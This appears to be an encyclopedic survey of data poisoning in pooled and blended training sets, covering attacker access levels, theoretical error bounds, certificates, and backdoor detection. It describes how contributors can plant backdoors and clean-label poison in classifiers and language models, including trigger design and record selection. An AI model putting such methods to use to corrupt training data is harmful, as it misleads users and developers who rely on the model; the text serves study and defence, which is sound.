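# Data poisoning in pooled and blended training datasets

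## What a pooled training set is and how records can poison it

Data poisoning means inserting or altering records in a machine-learning model's training data to change what the model learns. A record inserted or altered for this purpose is a *poisoned record*. Many models are trained on a *pool*, a training set that combines records from several sources. Hospitals combine patient records, banks combine client records, developers of language models crawl the public web, and companies mix purchased datasets with free ones and with text that another model generated. Each party or source whose records enter the pool is a *contributor*. The *data operator* is whoever assembles, stores and releases the pool and is responsible for its integrity.

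Poisoning is intentional, unlike an honest error such as a mistyped diagnosis, which can also damage a model. Statisticians often ignore this difference. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (Kamath, 2024) uses "contamination" for everything from a curator's mistake to a deliberate attack. Poisoning also differs from attacks on a finished model, in which the attacker manipulates the inputs the model receives in use rather than its training data. Generated text can also damage a model without an attacker. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes how generative models lose quality and variety when each generation trains on the output of earlier models.

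### How training turns records into behaviour

A record is one item of training data: a loan application with its outcome, an image with its label, a web page. A model is a function with a large number of adjustable values, its parameters, and training is a search for the parameters that bring the model's outputs as close as possible to what the records contain. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, write the search for an image classifier in a form equivalent to this:

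Θ* = arg min over Θ of Σᵢ L(F(xᵢ; Θ), zᵢ)

Here F(xᵢ; Θ) is the model's prediction for input xᵢ under parameters Θ, zᵢ is the label on that record, and L is a loss function, which grows as the prediction gets further from the label. Each record adds one term to the sum, and poisoned records count in the same way as clean ones, so both affect which parameters minimise the total. The same formula describes language models if the label is the next token of a text (a word or part of one). An attacker can therefore poison a language model with a document containing a sentence they want to make more likely in the model's output.

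Older spam filters show the process with nothing hidden. A naive Bayes filter counts how often each word occurs in the mail that its user has marked as spam and in the mail the user has kept, and those counts are its parameters. Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004), in *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*, give the rule by which such a filter turns its counts into the probability that a message containing a certain word is spam. In simpler notation it reads:

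probability of spam = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

Here p is the share of all mail that is spam, a is the share of spam messages that contain the word, and b is the share of legitimate messages that contain it.

Suppose half of all mail is spam, and the word "meeting" occurs in 20% of legitimate messages and 1% of spam. The rule gives a message containing the word a spam probability of about 5%. If spammers then put the word into 30% of their messages and the user marks those messages as spam, the probability rises to 60%. The word now counts as evidence of spam even in legitimate meeting invitations, although nobody has changed the filter's code or the user's legitimate mail.

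### Why operators pool data, and three kinds of pool

Parties usually pool data because one party's data is too small or too narrow. Hayes and Ohrimenko (2019), in *Contamination Attacks and Mitigation in Multi-Party Machine Learning*, consider a *closed group* of up to about twenty banks, hospitals or agencies that send their records to a central server, which trains one model for all of them. Competition, regulation and privacy keep the parties from showing each other their data, so the server may run on special hardware that keeps the records encrypted in memory and detects tampering during the computation. This doesn't prevent poisoning, because a dishonest party can falsify its records before sending them. The hardware also prevents honest parties from inspecting what the others sent. The one firm limit on an attacker in a closed group is that it can change only its own records.

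An *open web crawl* has no fixed list of contributors. The operator's software downloads whatever it finds, and most of the people who wrote the pages never chose to contribute. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, observed that attackers usually cannot access an existing training database but can often add new data to it. Their example was malware research, where malware writers are best placed to supply data because researchers collect specimens from web repositories and from honeypots, which are decoy machines set up to attract attacks.

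A *blend* merges datasets with different histories, such as a licensed archive, a public download and a batch of generated text. Xie and Hu attribute the growing use of generated data to a shrinking supply of human data. The operator of a blend decides how much each source contributes to training. This share, the source's *blending weight*, may differ from its share of the raw data. A blend inherits the weaknesses of everything in it, and even a purchased archive may contain crawled pages.

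### What attackers change, and to what end

An attacker can insert new records, alter the content of existing ones, or change only their labels. The US standards institute NIST (2025) counts all three as data poisoning, but it distinguishes attackers who control labels from those who do not. Attackers who do not control labels must use *clean-label poisoning*, in which every altered record still has a plausible, correct label. In NIST's malware example, anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform, and antivirus engines then label it. Clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned records than attacks with false labels, but a reviewer who checks only whether labels fit their records will pass every poisoned record.

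Poisoning attacks differ more in their aims than in their operations. An attacker may want *general degradation*, which makes a model so inaccurate that people stop using it. A *targeted error* is a wrong output on one or a few chosen inputs, such as a malware detector clearing one particular program. A *contamination attack* teaches the model a false link between an ordinary attribute and a label. Hayes and Ohrimenko give the example of banks that pool their records to train a model for mortgage decisions. One bank falsifies its own records so that the model associates, say, one gender with rejection. The other banks begin to turn away applicants of that gender, and the dishonest bank picks them up as customers. The attacker doesn't have to do anything more after training, since people with the attribute apply anyway. A *backdoor* is behaviour learned from poison that appears only when the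 input contains a chosen trigger, such as a sticker or an odd phrase, so somebody has to present the trigger after training.

These aims affect accuracy very differently. Khan and Abusaqer (2026) tested both in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, using three simple classifiers and 8,000 small training images from each of two standard collections. Giving random wrong labels to 20% of the images of handwritten digits cut the accuracy of a logistic regression from 90% to 83%, but a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) lost less than one point. They then planted a backdoor in 5% to 20% of the images, with a small white square as the trigger. The *attack success rate*, the share of targeted inputs on which the poisoned model does what the attacker wanted, was between 97% and 100%. Accuracy on ordinary images changed by little more than one point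 at most for digits and by at most 3.3 points for pictures of clothing. An operator who watched only accuracy would probably catch the wrong labels in the logistic regression and miss the backdoor. Five per cent is a lot of a large pool to poison, but one bank among ten equal contributors could do it by poisoning half of its own records.

These categories fit language models less well. According to *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), *targeted* and *untargeted* do not cover everything that can go wrong when the output is free text, and the trigger can be a concept, such as a topic of conversation, rather than the fixed string of characters used in early attacks.

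Learning theorists were already studying hostile contributors in the 1980s, under the name *malicious noise*, in which an adversary corrupts a share of the examples. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, relate the adversary in today's robust statistics to a stronger version of that one. Attacks on working software began with spam filters. Most of those that Graham-Cumming (2006) reviewed in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* added extra words to a spam message to get it delivered, without altering the training data. In March 2004, Stern and colleagues attacked the training data itself. They added about a hundred random words, drawn from the thousand most common in English, to each spam message, and the filter's precision (the share of messages it flagged that really were spam) fell from 0.85 to 0.67. They doubted that this would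 happen outside the laboratory, because the biggest spammers would all have to cooperate and a filter trained on plenty of clean mail would barely change. NIST dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms, but the spam experiment seems to have been earlier. In 2012 Biggio and colleagues attacked the support vector machine, a classifier that places a boundary between two classes. In sample runs on handwritten digits with 100 training records, a single record they designed raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Their attacker knew the entire training set, which they admitted was generally unrealistic. In 2017 Gu and colleagues put a backdoor in an image classifier for street signs, so that it mistook a stop sign with a sticker on it for a speed limit sign. Its accuracy on clean images fell by less than 1%. Their attacker ran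 the whole training process, which a contributor to a pool can't do.

### What attackers know and what they can reach

NIST grades an attacker's knowledge from *white-box*, meaning full knowledge of the training data and the model, to *black-box*, meaning almost none, with a wide *gray-box* range in between. Biggio and colleagues point out that an attacker without the real training set can work on a substitute from the same distribution, which makes full knowledge less necessary. A member of a closed group already has such a substitute in its own honest records.

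Access matters more, and it comes in four levels.

| Access level | What the attacker can change | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Member of the public | New pages or files, and existing ones that are open to editing | Whether the operator collects them; usually the labels |
| Contributor | Content and labels of all its own records | Every other contributor's records |
| Annotator or vendor | An annotator: labels on other people's records. A vendor: everything in the set it sells, before delivery | The rest of the pool |
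| Insider with write access | Any record from any source, including by deletion, and possibly after the checks have run | Whatever the operator's logs and backups preserve |

*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) likewise ties the strength of a poisoning attack to the attacker's access. One of ten equal contributors can poison at most 10% of the pool, while an insider has no such limit. In practice both may poison far fewer records than they could, so Hayes and Ohrimenko give their attacker a budget, the number of records it can falsify before detection becomes likely.

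The size of that budget depends on the operator's defences. A detector's *recall* is the share of poisoned records that it flags, and its *false positive rate* is the share of clean records that it flags wrongly. In a pool of a million records with 100 poisoned ones, a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate flags 90 of the poisoned records along with about 10,000 clean ones. Some methods compare the pool with a *trusted set*, a small body of data that the operator knows to be clean. *Provenance*, a record of where each item came from and who has changed it, lets the operator trace a bad record to its source and check the other records from there. A *certificate* is a proof that no poisoning below a stated size can change a given prediction or error, and it does not rely on detection.

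### Poison rate, poison count and blending weight

The standard mathematical description of a poisoned pool goes back to the statistician Peter Huber, who in 1964 modelled bad data as a mixture of two distributions:

(1 − ε)P + εQ

P is the distribution of clean records, and ε is the *poison rate*, the fraction of all training data that is poisoned. Q can be any distribution the attacker chooses, including one that closely resembles P. Each record independently comes from P with probability 1 − ε and from Q with probability ε.

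Huber's attacker chooses Q without seeing the clean records and can only add to them, roughly like somebody who posts pages for a crawler to find. Diakonikolas and Kane consider a stronger adversary, who can inspect all n records and then replace up to εn of them with anything, which is close to what an insider can do. A contributor falls somewhere between the two, since it fully controls its own share but can't see the rest.

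The *poison count* is the absolute number of poisoned records in the training data. In a dataset of N records, Huber's model yields εN of them on average, though *Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints* (2023) notes that the model's coin tosses set no upper bound on the actual number. A fixed count becomes a smaller rate as the pool grows, so 100 poisoned records are 1% of a dataset of 10,000 but 0.001% of one of 10 million. The mixture formula contains only the rate, but in some experiments on language models the count has mattered more.

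In a blend, the poison rate also depends on the weights. If source i receives a share wᵢ of training and a fraction εᵢ of that source is poisoned, the overall poison rate is the sum of the products wᵢεᵢ. In a hypothetical pool of one trillion tokens, a curated source supplies 1%, or 10 billion tokens, and 0.1% of that source, or 10 million tokens, is poisoned. This is 0.001% of the raw data. The operator gives the curated source 10% of a training run that is also one trillion tokens long. The run therefore reads the source ten times and processes 100 million poisoned tokens, so the poison rate in training is 0.01%. An operator who calculated the rate from the stored files would underestimate it by a factor of ten, although the number of distinct poisoned records is the same either way. Because the other 99% of the tokens share the remaining 90% of training, a poisoned token in the curated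 source gets eleven times the exposure of one elsewhere in the pool.

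## Theory: how much harm a few dishonest contributors can do

Learning theorists have worked out how much harm a given amount of poison can do in the worst case, whatever training algorithm the operator uses. Most of their results concern a classifier's *error*, the probability that it mislabels a new record from the clean distribution. The theorists measure the attacker's strength by α, the share of the training data that the attacker controls. The poison rate ε is at most α, and it is lower if the attacker leaves some of its records honest.

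### Limits for a single merged dataset

In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li (1993) considered a learner that requests records one at a time. Each record has probability α of coming from an adversary, who can supply any record and knows the true labelling rule, the clean distribution and the learner's internal state. Otherwise, the learner receives a correctly labelled record from the clean distribution. They proved that no learner can guarantee an error below α/(1 − α), even with unlimited data and computing time. At α = 10%, this limit is about 11%.

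In a simplified version of their proof, a bank wants to learn who repays loans, and it can't rule out either of two labelling rules. The rules agree on everyone except beekeepers, who always repay under one rule and never under the other. Suppose beekeepers make up α/(1 − α) of clean records. Clean records are 1 − α of the pool, so honest beekeeper records make up α of the pool, the same share as the adversary's records. The adversary can therefore match every honest beekeeper record with one that carries the opposite label. However large the pool grows, it then looks the same under either rule. The bank has to guess, and if it guesses wrong, it misclassifies every beekeeper, or α/(1 − α) of all applicants.

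The limit holds for the worst clean distribution, so the harm may be smaller in a pool without a group of the right size. Random mistakes are also far less harmful than mistakes chosen by an attacker. According to *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025), many efficient algorithms can reach any desired accuracy despite random label errors, as long as the error rate stays clearly below one half. In the bank's pool, random errors at such a rate would leave most beekeepers with the true label, and an algorithm could identify it from a large enough sample.

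Learners that see only one class tolerate less poisoning. Kearns and Li also studied rules that require several yes-or-no attributes to hold at once. A learner might have to infer such a rule from positive examples alone, such as malware specimens with no harmless files. With n attributes to choose from, this learner can tolerate only an α below the desired error divided by n − 1. For 21 attributes and a desired error of 10%, that limit is 0.5% of the examples.

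Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (2002), in *PAC learning with nasty noise*, studied the stronger adversary, who, like an insider, inspects the whole dataset before replacing records. (PAC, or "probably approximately correct", is the standard formal model of learning.) Against this adversary, the limit rises to 2α. If beekeepers make up 2α of the data, the adversary changes the labels on half of their records, leaving the bank with an even split of labels for beekeepers.

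Both limits apply to models that always give the same answer to the same input. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, proved that models whose answers are partly random can do better. A model that tosses a coin for each beekeeper gets half of them wrong on average under either rule, whereas a model with fixed answers may get all of them wrong.

| What the adversary can do | Best guaranteed error with fixed answers | Best guaranteed error with random answers | Both at α = 10% |
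|---|---|---|---|
| Supply each record with probability α | α/(1 − α) | ½ · α/(1 − α) | 11.1% and 5.6% |
| See all the data, then corrupt a share α | 2α | 1.5α | 20% and 15% |
| The same, but the learner knows how clean inputs are distributed | 2α | α | 20% and 10% |
| See all the data, then change only labels | 2α | α | 20% and 10% |

A bank may not want to decide loans at random, but Blanc also shows that deterministic predictions can do about as well as randomised ones if no single input makes up much of the data. Even an unlabelled trusted set can improve the guarantee, because the operator doesn't need labels to learn how clean inputs are distributed. In every row of the table, however, the error depends on α and doesn't fall as the pool grows.

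### Dishonest parties that send only correct labels

Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed (2019), in *Universal Multi-Party Poisoning Attacks*, asked what an attacker can achieve without false labels. In their model, m parties take turns sending records to a server, and the attacker controls k of them. The data from each corrupted party has to stay (1 − p)-close to honest data, which means roughly that a fraction 1 − p of it is still honest. Mahloujifar and colleagues then take any bad property of the finished model, such as a mistake on one particular applicant, and write μ for its probability after honest training. For every learning algorithm, they proved, some attack of this kind raises that probability to about

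μ^(1 − pk/m)

An attacker who fully controls half of the parties (p = 1, k/m = ½) can turn a 1% chance into a 10% chance. By the same formula, an attacker who corrupts one party out of ten can raise the 1% chance to 1.6% by controlling all of that party's data, or to about 1.05% by controlling a tenth of it. When pk/m is small, the increase is roughly proportional to pk/m.

The attacker chooses among records that an honest party could have sent. It simulates how training would continue after a given record, and favours records for which the simulation ends in the bad outcome. If the honest data is correctly labelled, the poison is too, which makes this a form of clean-label poisoning.

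The theorem has demanding conditions. Honest training must already have some chance of producing the bad outcome (μ > 0), because the attack only amplifies that chance. In the preprint of the same work, *Multi-party Poisoning through Generalized p-Tampering* (2018), the rise in average error depends on how much the error varies between honest training runs, so the attacker can't shift an error that doesn't vary. The attacker must also be able to draw samples from every party's distribution and to follow how the data sent so far affects the model. Mahloujifar and colleagues justify assuming such a capable attacker by analogy with cryptography, where security is defined against an attacker who has anything that might leak.

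In a pool of ten parties, then, the guaranteed effect of one dishonest member is small. An attacker can always do at least this much harm, whatever the algorithm and its defences, and attacks designed against a particular algorithm can do more.

### Pools that keep their sources apart

Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020) proved in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* that more data does reduce the harm if the operator tracks which source sent each record. Some of the same letters have different meanings in their paper. There are N sources with m records each, and k of the sources are honest. All honest records come from the same distribution. The adversary corrupts a share α of the sources, which must be less than half.

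The analysis covers two adversaries. A *fixed-set adversary* controls certain sources from the start, like a hacker who has broken into three particular hospitals. A *flexible-set adversary* reads all N datasets before deciding which to corrupt, more like an insider who can corrupt only a limited number of them. The flexible-set adversary is stronger because it can skew the pool just by choosing which honest datasets to destroy. Both know the clean distribution and the operator's algorithm, and can put anything into the sources they corrupt.

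The defence compares sources by their *discrepancy distance*:

d(Sᵢ, Sⱼ) = max over h of |Rᵢ(h) − Rⱼ(h)|

Here h ranges over the models that the operator's training could produce, and Rᵢ(h) is the average loss of model h on the records of source i. Two sources are close if each candidate model has about the same average loss on both. Training on either source then gives similar results, even if their records look different.

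The operator computes the distance between every pair of sources and keeps a source only if it is within a threshold distance of at least half of the others. The operator then trains the model on the remaining sources as usual. The threshold depends on s(m), a bound on how much any model's average loss on m honest records is likely to differ from its true average. This bound shrinks as m grows.

Honest sources pass the filter because each lies within s(m) of the truth and so within 2s(m) of every other honest source. A dishonest source passes only if it is close to at least half of the others, and with an honest majority at least one of those neighbours must be honest. Any model's average loss on the dishonest source therefore differs from the truth by at most 3s(m): up to 2s(m) between the source and its honest neighbour, plus s(m) between the neighbour and the truth. Dishonest sources make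 up at most a share α of what the filter keeps, so they distort the overall average by at most 3αs(m). The comparison between the trained model and the best possible one doubles this, and the chance variation in the honest data adds 2s(km):

excess error ≤ 2s(km) + 6αs(m)

In many common settings s(m) falls as 1/√m. Without constants and logarithms, the bound against a fixed-set adversary is then

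1/√(km) + α/√m

The term 1/√(km) is the error the operator would get from using all the honest data if it knew which data was honest, and α/√m is the error added by not knowing. Against a flexible-set adversary, the fourth root of α replaces α, though Konstantinov and colleagues believe this is an artefact of their proof. The operator can run the filter without knowing α, and the extra term disappears if nobody is dishonest.

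If ten banks each contribute 2,000 records and one bank is dishonest, then N = 10, m = 2,000, k = 9 and α = 0.1. The bound is 1/√18,000 + 0.1/√2,000 ≈ 0.0075 + 0.0022 = 0.0097. An honest bank that trains alone has a bound of 1/√2,000 ≈ 0.0224, so it gains from joining the pool despite the dishonest member. These figures are not error rates, since they omit constants and logarithms. Restoring the factors of 2 and 6 gives bounds of 0.028 for the pool and 0.045 for the lone bank. By that calculation, pooling is still slightly better with two dishonest banks out of ten but worse with three, although the missing logarithms could change the result when the bounds are close.

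Larger sources help more than additional ones. Ten sources with 200,000 records each and a thousand sources with 2,000 each both contain two million records. If a tenth of the sources are dishonest, the simplified bound is about 0.001 for the ten large sources and 0.003 for the thousand small ones, because α/√m doesn't depend on the number of sources. Konstantinov and colleagues proved that no learner can avoid this kind of harm entirely. For any learner, there is a clean distribution and a fixed-set adversary that push the error above α/(8m) with probability greater than 1/20, however many sources the pool has. This lower limit is of order α/m while the filter achieves α/√m, so the unavoidable error from dishonest sources may be well below what the filter guarantees. If the pool grows but the *number* of dishonest sources stays the same, α shrinks and the usual rate of learning returns.

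The guarantee no longer holds if the operator merges the sources without keeping track of where each record came from. Konstantinov and colleagues proved that any learner trained on the merged data can have an error above α/(8(1 − α)), again with a probability of more than 1/20, no matter how large m and N are. If one source in ten is dishonest, that error threshold is 1.4%.

Their proof again uses a rare kind of record. If 1 in 18 honest applicants is a beekeeper, the nine honest banks hold about 1,000 beekeeper records, and the dishonest bank can add 1,000 more with the opposite label. In the merged pool the labels balance, so the learner can only guess how to label beekeepers. If the records are still separated by bank, a model that is right about the beekeepers in the nine honest banks is wrong on half of the tenth bank's records, and the filter removes that bank. Provenance, which operators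 also use as a practical control, makes the better guarantee possible.

### Where the assumptions fail

Hospitals serve different populations, so their honest records don't come from one distribution. As two such hospitals supply more records, the distance between their datasets levels off above zero. A tight threshold would then exclude honest hospitals with unusual patients, and a loose one would let an attacker's data differ by just as much. Konstantinov and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Qiao that when sources differ in their inputs but share one labelling rule, an operator can robustly learn a separate model for each source but not a single model for all of them. They also cite earlier work by Konstantinov and Lampert, whose method weights the sources instead of filtering them but needs a trusted dataset and assumes a weaker adversary.

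An honest majority is a reasonable assumption in a closed group whose members sign a contract. On the open web, one attacker can register many domains, so an operator who treats each domain as a source has no firm limit on α, the fraction of sources that are dishonest.

The theorem also accounts for the number of records but not for computing time, even though finding the discrepancy distance requires a search over every candidate model. If a neural network can fit 2,000 arbitrary labels, its s(2,000) is not useful, so the theorem gives no meaningful guarantee for it at that sample size.

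Even when all the assumptions hold, a bound on average error gives little protection against a backdoor. If losses run from 0 to 1, changing 2% of a source's records moves any model's average loss on that source by at most 0.02. The threshold in the ten-bank example is about 0.045, again ignoring constants and logarithms, so a bank that poisons 40 of its 2,000 records would probably pass. The theorem still holds because clean records almost never contain the trigger, so the backdoor hardly affects average error.

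Contamination attacks affect average error only in proportion to the size of the group they target. If the excess error is one percentage point and all of it falls on a group that makes up 2% of applicants, half of that group receives a wrong decision. The ten-party experiments described later concern this kind of harm.

### Certificates

A certificate for a single prediction avoids the problem with averages because it can cover an input with a trigger as well as a clean one. Levine and Feizi proposed a simple way to obtain such certificates. The operator divides the pool into separate parts by a fixed rule, so that adding or removing one record affects only one part, then trains a model on each part and has the models vote on each new input.

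Suppose 50 models, each trained on a separate part of the pool, vote on a loan application, and 31 approve it while 19 reject it. An inserted record can corrupt at most one model, and at worst that model switches its vote, cutting the lead of 12 by two. Five inserted records would still leave a majority of 26 to 24, but six could produce a tie. The operator can therefore certify the approval against any five inserted records, whatever they contain. If the pool already holds up to five, a clean pool would have led to the same decision. An altered record may corrupt two models, because the rule that assigns records to parts may move it from one part to another.

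The same count works for contributors if the rule puts all of each contributor's data into the same part. With ten contributors and ten models, a vote of 8 to 2 withstands two dishonest contributors, since the worst outcome is 6 to 4. But each model then learns from only one contributor's data, which loses much of the benefit of pooling. If the rule ignores who supplied each record, the certificates can cover far fewer records than one contributor controls. A certificate that covers five records in a pool of a million covers 0.0005% of the data, while one of ten equal contributors supplies 10%.

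Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, certified ordinary training runs without dividing the data or adding a vote. They expressed the attacker's options, every training step and the model's errors on test records as one optimisation problem. Solving it exactly finds the most damaging attack within the attacker's limits and proves that none is worse. If the solver runs out of time, the best attack found so far shows how much damage is certainly possible, and the proven upper bound is still a valid, though pessimistic, certificate. Earlier methods for ordinary training compute only pessimistic bounds, and on the paper's test problems they couldn't certify any accuracy above 0%.

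So far the exact method works only on a tiny scale. Sosnin and colleagues used linear models with at most ten input features and between 80 and 320 training records, and gave the solver an hour per problem. On an artificial dataset of 100 records, the solver could prove an attack optimal only when five or fewer labels were changed. There are about 1.2 billion ways to choose six labels out of 100. Each certificate also applies to only one set of starting parameters and one order of the training records. Within those limits, the method can show what the worst attack looks like. On 320 records of diabetes patients, the worst changes to 50 of the recorded outcomes made the training loss oscillate instead of settling down.

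### How clean performance falls as the poison rate rises

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied how a language model's ordinary performance declines as the poison rate grows. They trained models in the style of OLMo, a family of open language models, and compared each poisoned model with a clean one that had the same architecture, number of training tokens and training schedule. Their measure was *perplexity* on clean text, which is lower when a model predicts the text better. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, approximately followed a power law:

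Δ ≈ C·ε^a

The exponent a determines how much dilution helps. If an operator adds enough clean data to cut the poison rate to a tenth, the damage falls to a hundredth when a = 2, to a tenth when a = 1, and only to about a third when a = 0.5. In the experiments, a was not a whole number. Both a and C drifted during training of a 774-million-parameter model, and at comparable stages of training both were higher in larger models. Halder and colleagues corrupted a larger fraction of the data than backdoor studies usually do, to measure general degradation.

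Smooth models predict a square law, a = 2. Suppose that training merely estimates an average, that the clean records average 0, and that every poisoned record has the value 10. The estimate moves to 10ε, in proportion to the poison rate. The clean loss has its minimum at 0, where its curve is flat, so the extra squared error is (10ε)², or 100ε². Halder and colleagues proved that the same thing generally happens whenever the losses are smooth and clean training ends at a proper minimum:

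θ_ε − θ₀ ≈ −εH⁻¹g

Δ ≈ ½ε² · gᵀH⁻¹GH⁻¹g

θ₀ and θ_ε are the model's parameters after clean and poisoned training. The vector g is the difference between the gradients of the poisoned and clean losses at θ₀, or roughly the direction in which the poison pulls. H and G are the curvatures of the training loss and of the loss on clean test data. Where H is small, the training loss is nearly flat and a little poison can move the parameters a long way.

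The square law doesn't contradict the limits of Kearns and Li, which grow roughly in proportion to α. In their proof, Kearns and Li choose a new clean distribution for each α, with a group of beekeepers of exactly the right size, whereas the square law applies when the clean data and the poison stay fixed as α shrinks.

A fractional exponent has to come from something that breaks the smoothness. Halder and colleagues propose heavy-tailed data, in which rare, extreme records carry much of the information. A learner that clips extreme values at a higher level keeps more of this information but also gives poisoned records more influence. The best clipping level depends on the poison rate, which leads to a fractional exponent.

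They worked this out exactly in a simplified regression model, where the probability of a value above t is t^(−q). The exponent is q/(q + 2) if the number of parameters grows in proportion to the number of records, and 2 − 2/q if records far outnumber parameters. For q = 2, these are 0.5 and 1. When records are scarce, a single poisoned record can overwhelm the parameter it affects, and the poison rate determines how many parameters are overwhelmed. With ample data, every parameter receives some poison, but many clean records dilute it. Simulations of the regression model matched both exponents.

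The connection to language models is still a hypothesis. Halder and colleagues suggest that limited training time acts like clipping, because a model learns slowly in directions where the loss is nearly flat, and training ends before it has learned the flattest ones. They found signs of the required heavy tail in a 168-million-parameter model trained on up to 3 billion tokens. Their theory predicts that the exponent in larger models rises from about 1 towards a value below 2 as training continues. They warn that the law may not hold at very small poison rates, where experiments are still needed.

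## Theory: whether poison that works can also stay hidden

Theorists have proved two results about detection that seem to contradict each other: effective poisoning always leaves a detectable trace, and a model can contain a backdoor that nobody can detect. Both hold because they concern different attackers and differ in what the defender has available.

### The trace that effective poison leaves

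*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) presents the *Conformal Separability Test*, which compares a dataset the operator knows to be clean with a version that somebody may have poisoned. The clean data must be *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of its records is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition, but it fails if the pattern of the records drifts over time.

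The test builds on conformal prediction, a method that gives a set of plausible labels for an input instead of a single label. Given a photograph of a stop sign, the method pairs it with each possible label, scores how badly the pair fits the dataset, and calculates the share of records that fit at least as badly. The label stays in the set if this share is above a threshold ε. If the data are exchangeable, the correctly labelled photograph is equally likely to rank anywhere among the records, so at ε = 5% the set excludes the correct label at most 5% of the time.

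The operator builds one set of labels from the clean data and another from the suspect data, and flags the input if the two sets have no label in common. If the suspect data is in fact clean and the two datasets are independent, both sets contain the correct label with probability at least (1 − ε)². At ε = 5%, the operator would then flag at most 9.75% of inputs. Suppose an attacker has poisoned the suspect data so that a stop sign with a sticker counts as a speed limit sign. For a sign with the sticker, the clean data gives the set {stop} and the poisoned data gives {speed limit}, so the operator flags it.

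Esfandiari and colleagues call an attack effective on an input if the attacker's label is missing from the clean set and is the only label in the poisoned one. The two sets then can't overlap, so the theorem follows almost directly from the definition. The theorem holds however much computing power the attacker has, but it covers only attackers who alter existing records, not those who add new records to create a false link, as someone who posts web pages for a crawler might.

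The general guarantee is also weak. Esfandiari and colleagues conclude that a reasonably fast algorithm can tell whether a once-clean source has been poisoned "with probability better than pure guessing". A test that is right 51% of the time would meet that standard. If an operator ran such a test on 1,000 sources, ten of them poisoned, it would flag about five poisoned sources and 485 clean ones.

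The test did much better than that in experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. The trigger was a small patch. At each poison rate, Esfandiari and colleagues ran the test on 500 images with the patch and 500 without it, none of them from the training data. These are the results at ε = 5%:

| Image set | Poison rate | Attack success rate | Triggered images missed | Clean images flagged |
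|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.002% | 69% | 48% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.01% | 98% | 6.4% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1% | 99.8% | 2.4% | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 100% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| GTSRB | 0.002% | 1.5% | 99.7% | 0.2% |
| GTSRB | 0.01% | 88% | 27.5% | 0.2% |
| GTSRB | 0.1% | 99.6% | 2.3% | 0% |
| GTSRB | 1% | 99.98% | 1.7% | 0% |

The test missed fewer triggered images when the attack was more effective, which the theory predicts. However, the poison rates understate how many images were poisoned, because the researchers poisoned a new random sample in every pass over the data. A rate of 0.01% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images is five images per pass, but up to 1,000 different images over 200 passes.

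They also tried Witches' Brew, an attack that slightly changes some training images so that the model misclassifies one chosen image, which the attacker leaves untouched. At a poison rate of 1.1%, the attack worked in 35 of 100 runs. With a looser threshold of 15%, the test missed 9% of the attacked images and wrongly flagged 3% of clean ones.

All these trials were easier than an operator's task. On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, the researchers compared a clean set with a poisoned copy of the same set, and an operator who had both could find every altered record by comparing the files. The harder case is a new delivery from a source whose earlier deliveries were clean, because an honest change in the source could also set off the test. The trials also measured whether the test flags triggered inputs to a model, not whether it can find poisoned records in a pool. Esfandiari and colleagues don't know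 the minimum amount of clean data the test needs.

### Telling a backdoor from a natural feature

Many operators have no clean version of their data to compare with. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that these operators can't tell a backdoor from a natural feature of the data without making some assumption about one or the other.

They demonstrated this on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by pasting computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats and leaving the labels unchanged. A model trained on the result was more likely to predict "cat" when they added a hat to a picture of something else. Each poisoned record shows a cat in a hat with the label "cat", and a dataset from photographers who put hats on their cats could look identical. A detector that sees only the data would have to flag both datasets or neither.

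Some triggers work without poisoning. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet model classify the picture as "tennis ball", whatever else it shows. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports natural counterparts of most known types of backdoor in models trained on clean data.

Every defence therefore depends on an assumption, and an attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it. Some detectors assume that poisoned records have unusual internal representations in the model. Others assume that the trigger is small or that poisoned records don't help accuracy on clean data. The hats are a large trigger, and clean-label poisoning can violate the assumption about accuracy. Even the certificates of Levine and Feizi give good accuracy only if the model doesn't need features that appear in few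 records. Khaddaj and colleagues consider that condition unrealistic for real datasets.

Their own proposal is to assume that the trigger is the *strongest* feature in the data. Let g(k) be a model's average score for the given label on records with a certain feature, when k other records with that feature are in the training data. The strength of the feature is the effect of adding one more:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

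A successful backdoor has to raise this score from low without poison to high with it, so s(k) must be large for some k. If a natural feature is even stronger, it would make a better trigger than the attacker's.

To find the strongest feature without knowing what it is, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 models, each on a random part of CIFAR-10, usually half. For each image, they fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's score on that image based on which other images the model was trained on. They searched for groups of images that strongly raise one another's scores. An exact search is too slow, so they ran an approximate one many times and removed the images that turned up most often, usually 10% of the dataset.

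They tested this on eight attacks with poison rates from 1.5% to 10%. Before the removal, accuracy on images with the trigger was between 11% and 76%. Afterwards it was between 83% and 85%, and accuracy on clean images had fallen by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

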